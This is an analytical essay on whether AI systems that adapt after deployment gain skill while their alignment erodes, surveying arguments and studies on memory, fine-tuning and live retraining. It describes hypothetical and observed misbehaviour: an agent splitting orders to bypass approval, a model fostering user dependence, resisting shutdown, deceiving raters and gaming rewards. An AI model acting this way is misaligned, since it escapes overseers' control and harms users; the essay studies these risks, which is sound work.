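# Does adaptation during deployment repair an AI system's skills while eroding its values?

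## What adapts in a deployed model, and how a widening gap would show

Adaptation during deployment is any change in an AI system's behaviour that results from what it encounters in use. A chatbot that remembers a returning user's diet has adapted, and so has a coding assistant whose maker retrains it every few hours on programmers' reactions. Such changes are usually meant to improve capability, or skill, which is how well a system does a task when it tries. Alignment is how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. If adaptation improves capability and alignment doesn't keep up, the difference between them, called the capability-alignment gap, grows. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

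Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text, code and commands to other software. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are adjusted to reduce errors. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Safety training comes late and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the well-rated kinds more likely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that all of this happens in large blocks before release. The developer then freezes the weights.

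The world keeps changing after a model is trained, so a coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March. Researchers call the difference between training situations and later ones distribution shift, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, trace it to four sources. First, a system's own actions can change its surroundings, as when a recommender changes what its users like. Second, markets, seasons and regulations change independently of the system. Third, the people in charge may change the goal. Fourth, some situations are new to the system because no finite training run covers everything.

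### Four routes of adaptation

With its architecture fixed, a model's output depends on its weights and its context, the text available to it when it answers. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write this as π_θ(· | c), a policy π with weights θ acting on context c. Experience can therefore affect the output only by changing the context, through prompts and stored memory, or the weights, through fine-tuning and live updates.

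In-context learning is the quickest way for a deployed model to adapt. For example, a user pastes in three invoices with the right accounting codes, and the model codes a fourth the same way. (Each worked example is called a "shot".) The model's weights don't change. The effect lasts only while the material remains in the context and disappears when the conversation ends. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares this limit to amnesia. The company behind the product controls the standing instructions and the user controls the requests, but documents that the system retrieves may come from people unknown to both.

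Stored memory carries context from one session to the next. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, written mostly when a user asked for one. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn memories from past chats since April 2025 without being asked, and the 2026 version updates them over time, so that a trip planned for July later becomes a trip taken in July. The weights again do not change; the system adds relevant memories to the context of a new chat. A memory can last for years. Users can correct or delete what they see in the memory summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may be incomplete and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A separate setting controls whether chats are used to train future models. Agents, which are systems in which a model takes many steps with software tools,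 can also keep memories, often as records of past attempts and their outcomes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the deployer, such as a bank or hospital building on another company's model, chooses the examples and changes the weights. The change persists through every conversation until the deployer replaces the model or the provider retires the base model.

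The remaining route updates the weights during use. One research version is test-time training, which updates a model on the inputs it has to handle and can raise its skill on them. The clearest commercial case is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each change lasts until a later update overwrites it. Cursor decides what counts as a reward and which version to release.

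Some of these routes are much more common than others. Every product built on a language model uses a prompt, and S&P Global (2026) notes that most deployed generative systems described as learning on the job are conditioning on that prompt. Memory has also become a mass-market feature, and OpenAI speaks of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Fine-tuning is a minority practice, at least among agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with no weight tuning, five fine-tuned on examples (three of them only for selected clients), and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams complained that a tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the base model changes. The sample is small, leans towards the researchers' own professional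 networks and dates from April to November 2025.

Fine-tuning has since become harder to get from OpenAI, which closed its self-serve service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. The software vendor Tessl notes that Google's and Amazon's cloud services still offer fine-tuning, and anyone can tune a model whose weights are public. Updating a model's weights while it is in use is still rare. Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor's code-completion tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching algorithm is not a language model. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general ones.

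So evidence about prompts and memory applies to nearly every product in use, while evidence about weights applies to far fewer. Weight changes still deserve attention because they are hard to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a network's weights. According to the Oxford essay, no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights", so a model that learns from its users might gradually overwrite its safety training. That is a sound reason to worry, but skills depend on the same weights and could be damaged in the same way, so it doesn't show whether safety training or skills would erode first.

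A result about alignment under one method of adaptation may not carry over to another, because the methods have different strengths and weaknesses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested prompt-based methods, supervised training, reinforcement learning and context compression under the same protocol. Reinforcement learning during use was best at handling facts that had changed since training, but noisy rewards disrupted it. Compressing the context made systems more efficient but did little to improve their ability to learn new tasks.

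### What the usual measures capture

Capability is the easier property to measure. Researchers give the system a set of tasks with checkable answers and count the share it completes.

Alignment has no such direct score, since nobody can measure a system's aims directly. Most studies send the model a list of harmful requests and have a judge, often another model, sort the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share it fulfils. Both are easy to measure and repeatable, but they cover a narrow part of what alignment means, and it is unclear whether a refusal reflects a value or only a habit. A model that declined every request would score 100%, so a refusal rate means little without a check on how often the model declines harmless requests.

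Testing whether Cursor's Composer refused harmful requests would not have detected an unintended change that adaptation produced in the model. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Over successive updates, it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward.

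### A test that covers both

To show that adaptation widens the gap, a study has to measure skill and alignment before and after the same adaptation. Combining a skill gain from one experiment with a safety loss from another proves little, because the experiments may have used different models, data or amounts of training.

The test also needs an unadapted copy of the model in the same new conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in familiar conditions, but only 95% after its deployer moves it to a new setting and fine-tunes it there. Those two figures do not show whether the fine-tuning caused the drop. If an unadapted copy also refuses 95% in the new setting, the setting caused the entire drop.

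Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the skill half of such a test. They gave agents built on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of 109 tasks across four environments, including a code repository and a database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and ran an unadapted copy through the same tasks in the same order. The unadapted agent succeeded on 28.8% of tasks on average. Keeping successful past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. One of their two weight-update methods, used on its own, left success slightly below the baseline, at 27.1%, so a study has to measure the skill gain rather than assume it. A full test would also give both copies a list of harmful requests at the same points in the stream.

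Given both measurements, the gap can widen in three ways:

- Skill rises while alignment falls. Adaptation itself has done damage, and the system is more able to act on it.
- Skill rises while alignment stands still, or improves by less. Nothing has been lost, but the failures that remain come from a more capable system.
- Both fall, and alignment falls further. The system has become worse all round, and what it can still do is less reliably under control.

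The right response depends on what changed. If alignment has fallen, a developer might protect or repeat the safety training. If alignment has stayed the same while skill has grown, nothing needs repair, but more alignment work is needed to match the new skill. A general decline suggests that the update was too crude and the developer should consider dropping it.

### Why the verdict depends on the scale

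Skill and alignment have no common unit, so changes in them are hard to compare. In another invented case, a model's task success rises from 60% to 70% after adaptation, and its refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 99% to 97%. The model is assumed to fulfil every harmful request it does not refuse.

| Way of counting | Task success, 60% to 70% | Refusals, 99% to 97% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | up 10 | down 2 |
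| Failures | 40% to 30%, a quarter fewer | 1% to 3%, three times as many |
| Odds (successes or refusals per failure) | 1.5 to 2.3, up by a factor of 1.6 | 99 to 32, down by a factor of 3.1 |

The model has gained ten percentage points of skill and lost two of safety, and its rate of harmful compliance has tripled from 1% to 3%. On a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, it now fulfils 3,000 of them, up from 1,000. The change looks favourable in percentage points, but the number of failures seems a better guide to harm, since the fulfilled requests are the ones that hurt people.

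In that example, skill rose and refusals fell on any scale, and the choice of scale affected only the size of the loss. When both measures move in the same direction, the scale can determine whether the gap appears to widen or narrow. Suppose task success drops from 60% to 50% and refusals of harmful requests drop from 99% to 95%. Skill has fallen by ten percentage points and refusals by four, so the gap has narrowed when measured in points. But unsuccessful tasks are up by a quarter while harmful compliance is five times what it was, so the gap has widened a great deal when measured by failures.

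A refusal rate of 99% can rise by only one point, so a disturbance with no particular direction will tend to register as a safety loss, while task success at 60% can move either way. Small samples can also mislead when the refusal rate starts this high. In a test of 100 harmful requests, a rise in compliance from 1% to 3% means the model complied with three requests instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests, the same rise is from ten to thirty, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

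Real results raise the same difficulty. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary software tasks, then tested it on requests for risky code with and without that memory. With the memory, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and harmful compliance rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A study could report this as a 45-point fall in refusals, a 20-point rise in harmful compliance, or a 34-fold increase in harmful compliance. The fall in refusals alone would overstate the new harm, because the adapted agent neither refused nor gave a working harmful answer to a quarter of the requests. If a study gives only the change in one rate, without the starting level and the other rate, readers can't tell how much harm was added.

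## The case that experience corrects skills but not values

One argument for a widening gap starts from a difference between mistakes and bad values. A mistake tends to get in the way of whatever the system is trying to do, and a bad value doesn't. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A false belief or a poor method leads to failures that the system can notice.
2. A slightly wrong value leads to no such failure, because by its own lights the system is succeeding.
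3. Adaptation therefore moves skills toward an external standard, and values toward whatever the system already wants.
4. Growing skill also creates new options, and nobody has tested the system's values on them.

Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it tends to choose actions that bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. Its values are the wants that guide most of its choices.

### How a system finds its own mistakes

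The best-known statement of the first step comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back". In training, this happens mechanically through gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. A faulty way of forming beliefs causes many wrong predictions, so gradient descent repairs that too. Yudkowsky also argues that questions about what the world is like, and what each action would do to it, have close to a single set of right answers. Very different tasks therefore push a system toward the same answers.

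Even careless training can improve a model's general skill. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), Lucius Bushnaq of Goodfire AI imagines a team that means to train a model on weather data but loads Spanish Wikipedia by accident. The model may do poorly on weather but still know more than it did before. General skill helps with almost any task, so developers can improve it without aiming very precisely.

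Bushnaq's main example covers a deployed model with frozen weights, which gradient descent can no longer correct. Suppose that, through a quirk of the training data, problems involving logarithms almost always had answers beginning with 2. The model learns a sound general method for logarithms, which it needs for the other digits, but also a strong tendency to put a 2 first. In deployment, it has to model a suspension bridge in a storm and uses a wrong logarithm in the calculation. The result conflicts with other figures, or some code that depends on it won't compile, or the bridge model performs badly. The model looks for the fault, traces it to the logarithm and recalculates, this time ignoring its tendency to put a 2 first. It might also catch the error much sooner, before any of this appears in its written reasoning.

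The model made that correction without a trainer. It only had to be pursuing a goal and still able to reason well enough to identify what had gone wrong. But unless it can save a note about the correction to memory, it will start the next conversation with the faulty rule again.

### Why a wrong value can persist

Bushnaq's second example begins with a similar flaw in the data. A developer wants to teach a model to be nice and to value niceness, but the people rating its answers score flattery slightly higher. As with the logarithms, the model learns something unintended along with what the developer wanted. It values things that seem nice, but it also values making people psychologically dependent on it when it can.

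Now the model notices from its own behaviour that it seems to want people to depend on it. Bushnaq thinks that, by default, it won't correct this. A user's growing dependence doesn't stop code from compiling or contradict a measurement. The model may form an opinion about the desire and decide to drop it. But it may also decide that it doesn't care about being nice, or merge flattery and niceness into a new trait that leads to different conduct from either. Its existing values determine which of these happens. Bushnaq describes the process as self-correction toward a fixed point of the system's current goals, a state in which the system, judging by its own values, finds nothing left to change. A different starting mix of values can lead to a different fixed point.

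Bushnaq considers the objection that the model might want to have the values its developers intended. It would then treat the wish for dependence as an error and try to remove it. Bushnaq accepts this but points out that the developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. The model could therefore correct its own values only if its developers had already got the most important one right.

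Nate Soares, also of MIRI, puts the contrast more abstractly in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He compares good reasoning to the bottom of a bowl, where a ball ends up no matter where on the side it is released, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. The goal that the reasoning serves can vary without making the reasoning worse, and Soares sees no similar pull drawing a system's goals toward what its developers want. An ordinary example makes this plausible. A doctor trying to eradicate malaria and a speculator trying to corner the market in malaria drugs both need to know how the disease spreads. Better knowledge makes each of them more effective but gives neither much reason to adopt the other's aim.

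Values can still change under this account. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) suggests that an agent that keeps learning after release, in ways that leave lasting changes, may come to treat its various values as special cases of a simpler principle. Some people make a similar move from everyday moral intuitions to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. A conflict between two of the agent's values, such as when an honest answer would be unhelpful, could prompt this shift, as could a situation in which human preferences are unclear. Developers sometimes encourage such reflection. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. The outcome might be a wider circle of moral concern or something monstrous. If the agent has stored memory, the change in values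 can outlast the chat and reach other copies of the model that share that memory.

### How growing skill creates untested options

The fourth step requires explaining how a system gets beyond the situations it was trained on. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), names three ingredients of open-ended learning: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas build on earlier ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they would have proposed ideas, thrown out the ones that failed and built on the rest. Natural selection works through the same three steps with genetic variation. So did AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining which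 play was good.

A system that generates without selecting produces nonsense, and Byrnes gives the example of the many misleading AI-made pictures in image searches. A system that selects without accumulating returns to its starting point after every session. A learner that does all three can go far beyond what anyone taught it.

Such a learner also causes its own distribution shift, because each discovery it keeps lets it do things that weren't possible when its values formed. Byrnes explains that skill survives this shift better than alignment does because the cycle of generating, selecting and accumulating works in any orderly environment, where the learner can keep checking its beliefs and plans against results. It has no comparable way to check which outcomes are good.

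Suppose a company's purchasing agent was trained to ask a manager before placing any order above £10,000. Over several months it tries different ways of getting deliveries sooner and stores the ones that work in its memory. One of them is to split a large order into several small ones, which avoids the wait for approval. The agent can see that this works because the goods arrive earlier. But its training never covered whether it should still ask a manager when it splits an order, and nothing in the delivery records would lead it to consider the question.

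In early 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have the full cycle to any significant degree, mainly because they could accumulate what they learned only within a context window or during a developer's training runs. ChatGPT's memory and Cursor's live retraining of Composer have since partly removed that limit. An agent's stored record of which strategies succeeded is closer to the kind of discovery Byrnes had in mind than a remembered travel plan is.

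Yudkowsky, Soares and Bushnaq all support the argument with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it gave our ancestors drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that had this effect in their surroundings. Their descendants invented contraception but kept the desire. Bushnaq contrasts this with how people correct a skill. A surge of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hurts their performance in a maths test, so people try to stay calm in tests because they want to do well. Few people try to adjust their sexual desire so as to have more children. The analogy illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about AI, because it is a single case and its meaning is disputed, given that humans still have children. Byrnes also considers evolution too different from AI training to teach detailed lessons, and prefers to imagine a designer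 who wrote the human drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa and then left. He acknowledges that even this comparison differs from AI development in an important way, since AI developers can stay and watch.

### Uncorrected values and eroded values

The second and third steps show at most that values may stay the same while skills improve. A model released with a tendency to make users depend on it would have the same tendency a year later, and would be better at acting on it. The gap between its skills and its values would have widened even though its values hadn't eroded. Repeating the original safety training wouldn't help, because the flaw came from that training.

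This limits what the argument can explain. If experience merely fails to correct values, a model's refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests should stay roughly level as it adapts. But when Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent a memory of its own strategies, its refusal rate fell by nearly half. A fall that large needs another cause, whether pressure against the trained behaviour or disruption of it.

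One possible cause is feedback that rewards departures from intended conduct. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares deployment with learning on the job. People who earn more by billing more hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, sales staff often get better at manipulating others, and writers whose success depends on engagement may drift toward whatever grabs attention. A developer can choose the training tasks before release and remove those that teach bad habits, but after release much of the feedback comes from the work itself, and by default nobody has selected it with alignment in mind. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits was a mild example of feedback rewarding unintended behavior.

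Human ratings don't remove the problem. Yudkowsky points out that raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the errors as well. Bushnaq adds that a good value can reduce a system's reward. A model with something like human empathy might put some of its effort into wondering whether solving endless maths problems is the best use of its time, so training would favour a model with a narrower aim that simply solved them. In such cases feedback does change values, but for the worse.

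How often this happens is an empirical question, and it will differ from job to job. A tutoring service that rewards its model for students' later exam results puts different pressure on it than one that rewards minutes spent in the app. The method of adaptation also matters, because reward can change a model through weight updates or through a memory that keeps whatever succeeded, but a prompt with a few examples involves no reward. The general argument can't replace experiments that test this premise directly by using feedback that rewards shortcuts.

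Soares makes the stronger claim that growing skill itself breaks alignment. In the illustration, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to work well far outside its training, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". Its training against wishful thinking still holds because accurate beliefs serve any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails because a system that is switched off can't achieve its goals.

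This reasoning applies to a system that pursues its goals consistently over long periods and whose acceptance of shutdown is a trained reflex rather than one of those goals. If either condition is missing, the conflict is weaker or absent. Soares acknowledges that the claim is hard to test early. On this view, a model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence that alignment is easy, and people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. Results from current systems can therefore support or weaken the milder claims about uncorrected values and bad feedback, but they can do little to settle this one.

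Values might also erode through random change. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. Alignment is a very particular arrangement of weights and memories, so a long series of haphazard changes should tend to destroy it, much as the pot loses its heat. They also raise a good objection to this idea. Developers would notice and correct open misbehaviour, so a drifting system would have to reach misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very particular arrangement. This leaves unexplained why systems would drift from alignment to hidden misalignment and not back. One possibility is that far more sets of goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

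They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step. The simulation replaced detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose traits it drew from the agents still present. Alignment declined slowly because the agents most prone to drift were soon gone. After t steps, the typical remaining agent took about t steps to drift, so the chance of drifting at any one step was roughly c/t for some constant c, and the total loss grew like c·ln(t). Alignment therefore fell about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When the researchers started with fewer slow-drifting agents, misalignment built up much faster. The simulation can't show which way real systems drift, since its agents could become misaligned but never drifted back. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current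 language-model agents. One reason they give is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was not trained to be harmless or honest, produced mostly benign reasoning.

### Where the world is slow to answer

The first step of the argument is also less secure than the logarithm example suggests. A compiler reports an error within seconds, but much of the work people give AI systems has no such check. Byrnes lists law, military strategy, macroeconomics, moral philosophy and running a business among the fields without an outside source of perfect judgement. If a model gives poor pension advice, the client may not discover the mistake for thirty years, and the model may never receive that feedback. Where feedback is late, sparse or impossible to check, a flawed skill can persist just as a flawed value does, so there is no reason to expect the gap between skills and values to widen.

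Feedback that does arrive can mislead because it is often a user's reaction rather than the outcome of the task. A confident wrong answer may please the user as much as a right one. A model that learns from such reactions gets better at sounding right, which improves its skill at persuasion but probably makes it less honest.

Byrnes replies that internal judgement can stand in for external feedback. Mathematicians built nearly all of modern mathematics before there were proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof. They relied on a sense of which ideas were plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already knew. This sense, which Byrnes calls discernment, improved with practice even though no outside authority was marking their work. Most research needs both evidence and discernment, because researchers must judge which evidence to look for and what to make of it. Sometimes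 no new evidence is needed, because the answer is in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

Byrnes sees some truth in the cynical reply that the fields without outside checks are the ones that have made little progress in fifty years, but considers it much too strong. Language models clearly have some discernment already. They usually give a sensible answer when asked whether an idea is plausible, and in their written reasoning they often stop and reconsider what is causing an error.

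I think the reply rescues the first step only in part...

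## The case that alignment keeps pace, and the case that adaptation has no direction of its own

Some researchers argue that alignment carries over to new situations at least as well as skill does, so adaptation should leave the gap between the two unchanged or even narrow it. Others see no built-in tendency either way and expect adaptation to strengthen whatever its data and feedback contain.

### Why judging might be easier than doing

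Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually involves two networks. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score answers, and a policy, the model that users will eventually talk to, learns to write answers that score well. One paper on the method conjectured that the reward model copes better with unfamiliar cases than the policy does. Millidge (2024) takes up this conjecture in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* and thinks something similar holds in general. Judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of human values should extend further than its ability to act on the world.

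Part of the evidence is that developers can often build a reward model by adding a single small layer to a large language model. The layer turns the language model's internal state into a score. If such a small layer is enough, the language model must already contain most of what the scoring requires. Millidge's explanation is that people love to discuss their values, so a network that learns to predict text learns those values along with everything else. If that is right, a system can learn what people value without the kind of feedback that a failed calculation provides.

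Millidge also thinks that uncertainty is less of a problem for a judge than for an agent. A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and will generally do fine. An agent that is unsure how to reach a goal can't rely on a rule like that, because it has to try things and work out which mistakes to guard against. But a model that assumes every doubtful request is harmful will refuse many harmless ones.

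Millidge's remaining reasons are more general: checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, adults criticise outcomes far more easily than they achieve them, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. The human examples are weaker evidence because a child judges by its own wishes, while an aligned system has to judge by someone else's.

Judging a result is not always easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike and an audience discuss several exceptions. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike, an alignment researcher, still thinks judging is the easier task in academic research, including research on alignment. The difficulty of judging depends heavily on what people have to judge. Anyone can see that a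 comfortable retirement is a good outcome, but few people can tell whether a particular pension plan will lead to one. Millidge's argument is strong for outcomes that someone has already described, but weaker for plans whose results are hard to foresee.

Alignment also depends on whether a system acts on good judgement. During training, the reward model connects judgement to behaviour. After release it usually plays no part, so good behaviour depends on what the policy has already learned. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how training instils values in the part of a system that acts from habit rather than by planning. Millidge also warns that a policy optimised directly against a reward model may find answers that score well without being good, particularly if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. A system that keeps updating during use has more time to find such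 answers.

### Why new skills might bring new supervision

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, made a related comparison on the podcast AXRP (2023). Everybody knows that molecular machines shouldn't take people apart, even though nobody knows which 20 proteins would start the process of building those machines out of biological parts. Human preferences already cover technologies that no one can build yet, so a system that has learned those preferences will have some guidance when the technology arrives.

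Pope also argues that a system can improve at a task only if something separates its better attempts from its worse ones. In chess and Go the rules do this perfectly, so a program can practise against itself and far surpass any human. In most other fields, evidence of which attempts are better has to come from experiments or labelled examples, and it doesn't transfer very far. For example, scientists who worked out how to edit genes with CRISPR did not then know how to build molecular machines. Pope infers that the evidence a system needs to learn a skill will also help people supervise it. If a model bases a design on past experiments it has looked up, a supervisor can look at the same experiments.

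The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that some habits of thought, such as good scientific method, help in every field. Pope agreed that AI systems will eventually learn from data better than people do, but maintained that they will still need data from each new field. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, posed a harder case in an October 2023 debate, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, in which a future model proposes a DNA sequence and asks whether to put it into an organism. The human sees nothing wrong and approves, the organism spreads, and two days later everyone dies. Pope replied that a model could become that good at bioengineering only by learning from data that distinguished good designs from bad ones, and that people could at least partly interpret those distinctions.

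This shows that the evidence needed for supervision will often exist, but not that anyone will use it. For example, the imagined purchasing agent learned from records to split large orders to avoid waiting for approval. A manager could discover this by reading the same records. But Cursor retrains Composer on far more text than its staff could read, so they have to rely on automatic tests, which find only the problems somebody thought to test for.

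*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) also rejects the comparison with human evolution. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but culture let humans pass some of their learning on. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at two per second. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture gathers knowledge about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution does. Pope concludes that human abilities rose so quickly because evolution had been wasting nearly all of this learning. AI developers waste nothing on that scale, since they use most of their computing power to train one large model instead of breeding millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope adds that each person learns afresh from birth, so someone who grows up with contraception is the product of a new training run, not of one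 that evolution completed in an earlier environment.

Stored memory weakens this contrast a little, because it lets a chatbot keep some of what it learns after a conversation ends, much as culture preserves knowledge after people die. But nothing suggests that chatbots learn billions of times more in conversations than in training, so this similarity is no reason to expect a comparable jump.

Pope also considers how ordinary technical progress affects alignment methods. The article lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as more efficient training and new architectures. Pope expects that none of the advances would catastrophically disrupt any of the techniques, although engineers would have to retune some of them. Pope urges researchers to check this by pairing techniques and advances at random. In the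 debate with Shapira, Pope compared the situation to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would do badly on a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to build a new one. The comparison supports optimism about developers who revise their methods with each new model, but it gives less reason for optimism about a deployed system that keeps changing while nobody retunes anything.

Pope sees more risk in AI systems that continually refine their own training data than in other kinds of progress. A model's values come much more from its data than from its architecture, and strange feedback loops could move it away from values that people would accept. Pope still thinks the risk is manageable, but is least optimistic about the kind of progress that most resembles adaptation during deployment and so matters most for the capability-alignment gap. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a hopeful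 essay, similarly concedes that language models are the easiest possible version of the problem. They have no effective long-term memory, so a developer has to keep one aligned only until its context resets. Memory features and live updates remove some of that advantage.

### Understanding a wish and sharing it

A more capable model should also be better at working out what its users want. Older discussions of AI risk often featured a genie that grants wishes too literally. In Yudkowsky's version, the genie gets your mother out of a building by throwing her out instead of carrying her to safety. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett imagines an exchange about this genie in which one side argues that language models acquired common sense fairly easily, so MIRI's researchers should become more hopeful. A reader's comment on Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn”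 discourse* argues that language models' training data, which presumably includes millions of personal anecdotes, case law and thousands of philosophy books, is a far more detailed specification than the crude drives that humans start with. The commenter also quotes users who feel that Claude understands them even when their prompts are vague and full of mistakes.

Adaptation could improve this kind of understanding. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) explains that the meaning of a request depends on the situation, shared culture and everything the two parties have said to each other before. Stored memory supplies some of that history. The article also warns that AI agents still have enormous room to get a request wrong. For example, an agent sent for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks.

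In Barnett's exchange, MIRI's researchers reply that their argument was always about whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it could understand them. Barnett accepts that distinction and makes the narrower claim that human values are not very hard to specify, since GPT-4 already knows a good approximation of them. Bushnaq also doesn't think the main obstacle is that AI systems misunderstand what their supervisors want. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes perfectly, so understanding what people want is a skill that a system can use for good or bad ends. A chatbot that remembers how lonely a user is could use that memory to encourage them to call a friend or to keep them talking to it.

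Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that an AI that understands people will also care about them. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they trace human empathy partly to a shortcut. People have similar brains, so a person can imagine what someone else feels by using the same machinery that produces their own feelings. Gradient descent can't use this shortcut, because an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse. Another page on the site, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, adds that there are many reasons an AI might act nicely 95% of the time, and that these need not lead to a good outcome for humanity.

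Pope can accept the distinction between knowing and caring and still be optimistic. On Pope's account, training on human ratings leads a model to repeat the patterns of thought that people rated highly, not to pursue the ratings themselves. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the researcher Sam Marks is less sure. Raters reward what looks good to them, so a model clever enough to make errors they miss may learn to deceive them. And if the thumbs-up button is pressed during training exactly when the person is happy, the model might come to value either the button press or the person's happiness. Evidence that a model understands people very well doesn't resolve this disagreement about what a model learns from ratings.

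### Why a frozen system can also become unsafe

Preventing a system from adapting also has risks. Behdin and colleagues argue that because the world will change anyway, a fixed system will either "degrade unsafely" or need human intervention, which brings further risks. This is their reply to the objection that a fixed system is safer because testers can catalogue its failures before release. If a pharmacy freezes its chatbot in January and a regulator withdraws a drug in March, for example, some of the chatbot's previously safe answers become dangerous. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the general problem with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stops learning eventually fails as the friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They suggest that continual learning could also help a system adopt new safety rules without retraining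 from scratch.

They limit their claim to deployments with a reward signal that operators can trust. But their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and how often users accept a suggestion. These measure whether people use a product, and a recommender that fosters compulsive use could score well on all of them. For the pendulum, working well and working safely are the same thing, so feedback on performance also protects safety. The case for continual learning is much weaker where a harmful act can also count as a success, as when a chatbot gives a satisfied user working instructions for a crime.

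Behdin and colleagues recommend that operators continually monitor safety limits and keep a fallback version ready. Lyft, for example, alternated between matching policies in its live service to measure their effects before a global rollout. But Behdin and colleagues also criticise ordinary retraining because people decide when it happens, which ties the system to what people already know. For safety, keeping that decision with people may be worth the lost performance.

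### Adaptation as neutral reinforcement

Nora Belrose, who wrote the essay *AI is easy to control* with Pope, doubts that learning during use favours skill over alignment. Byrnes worried that experiments on a system that keeps learning go out of date as soon as it does anything, even reading the morning newspaper. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose replies that researchers can include this learning in their experiments. Belrose says it is less stable than training on a fixed dataset, but the instability "hurts capabilities as well as alignment". Anyone who expects the gap between the two to widen therefore needs a specific argument that alignment will suffer significantly more and that testers won't notice.

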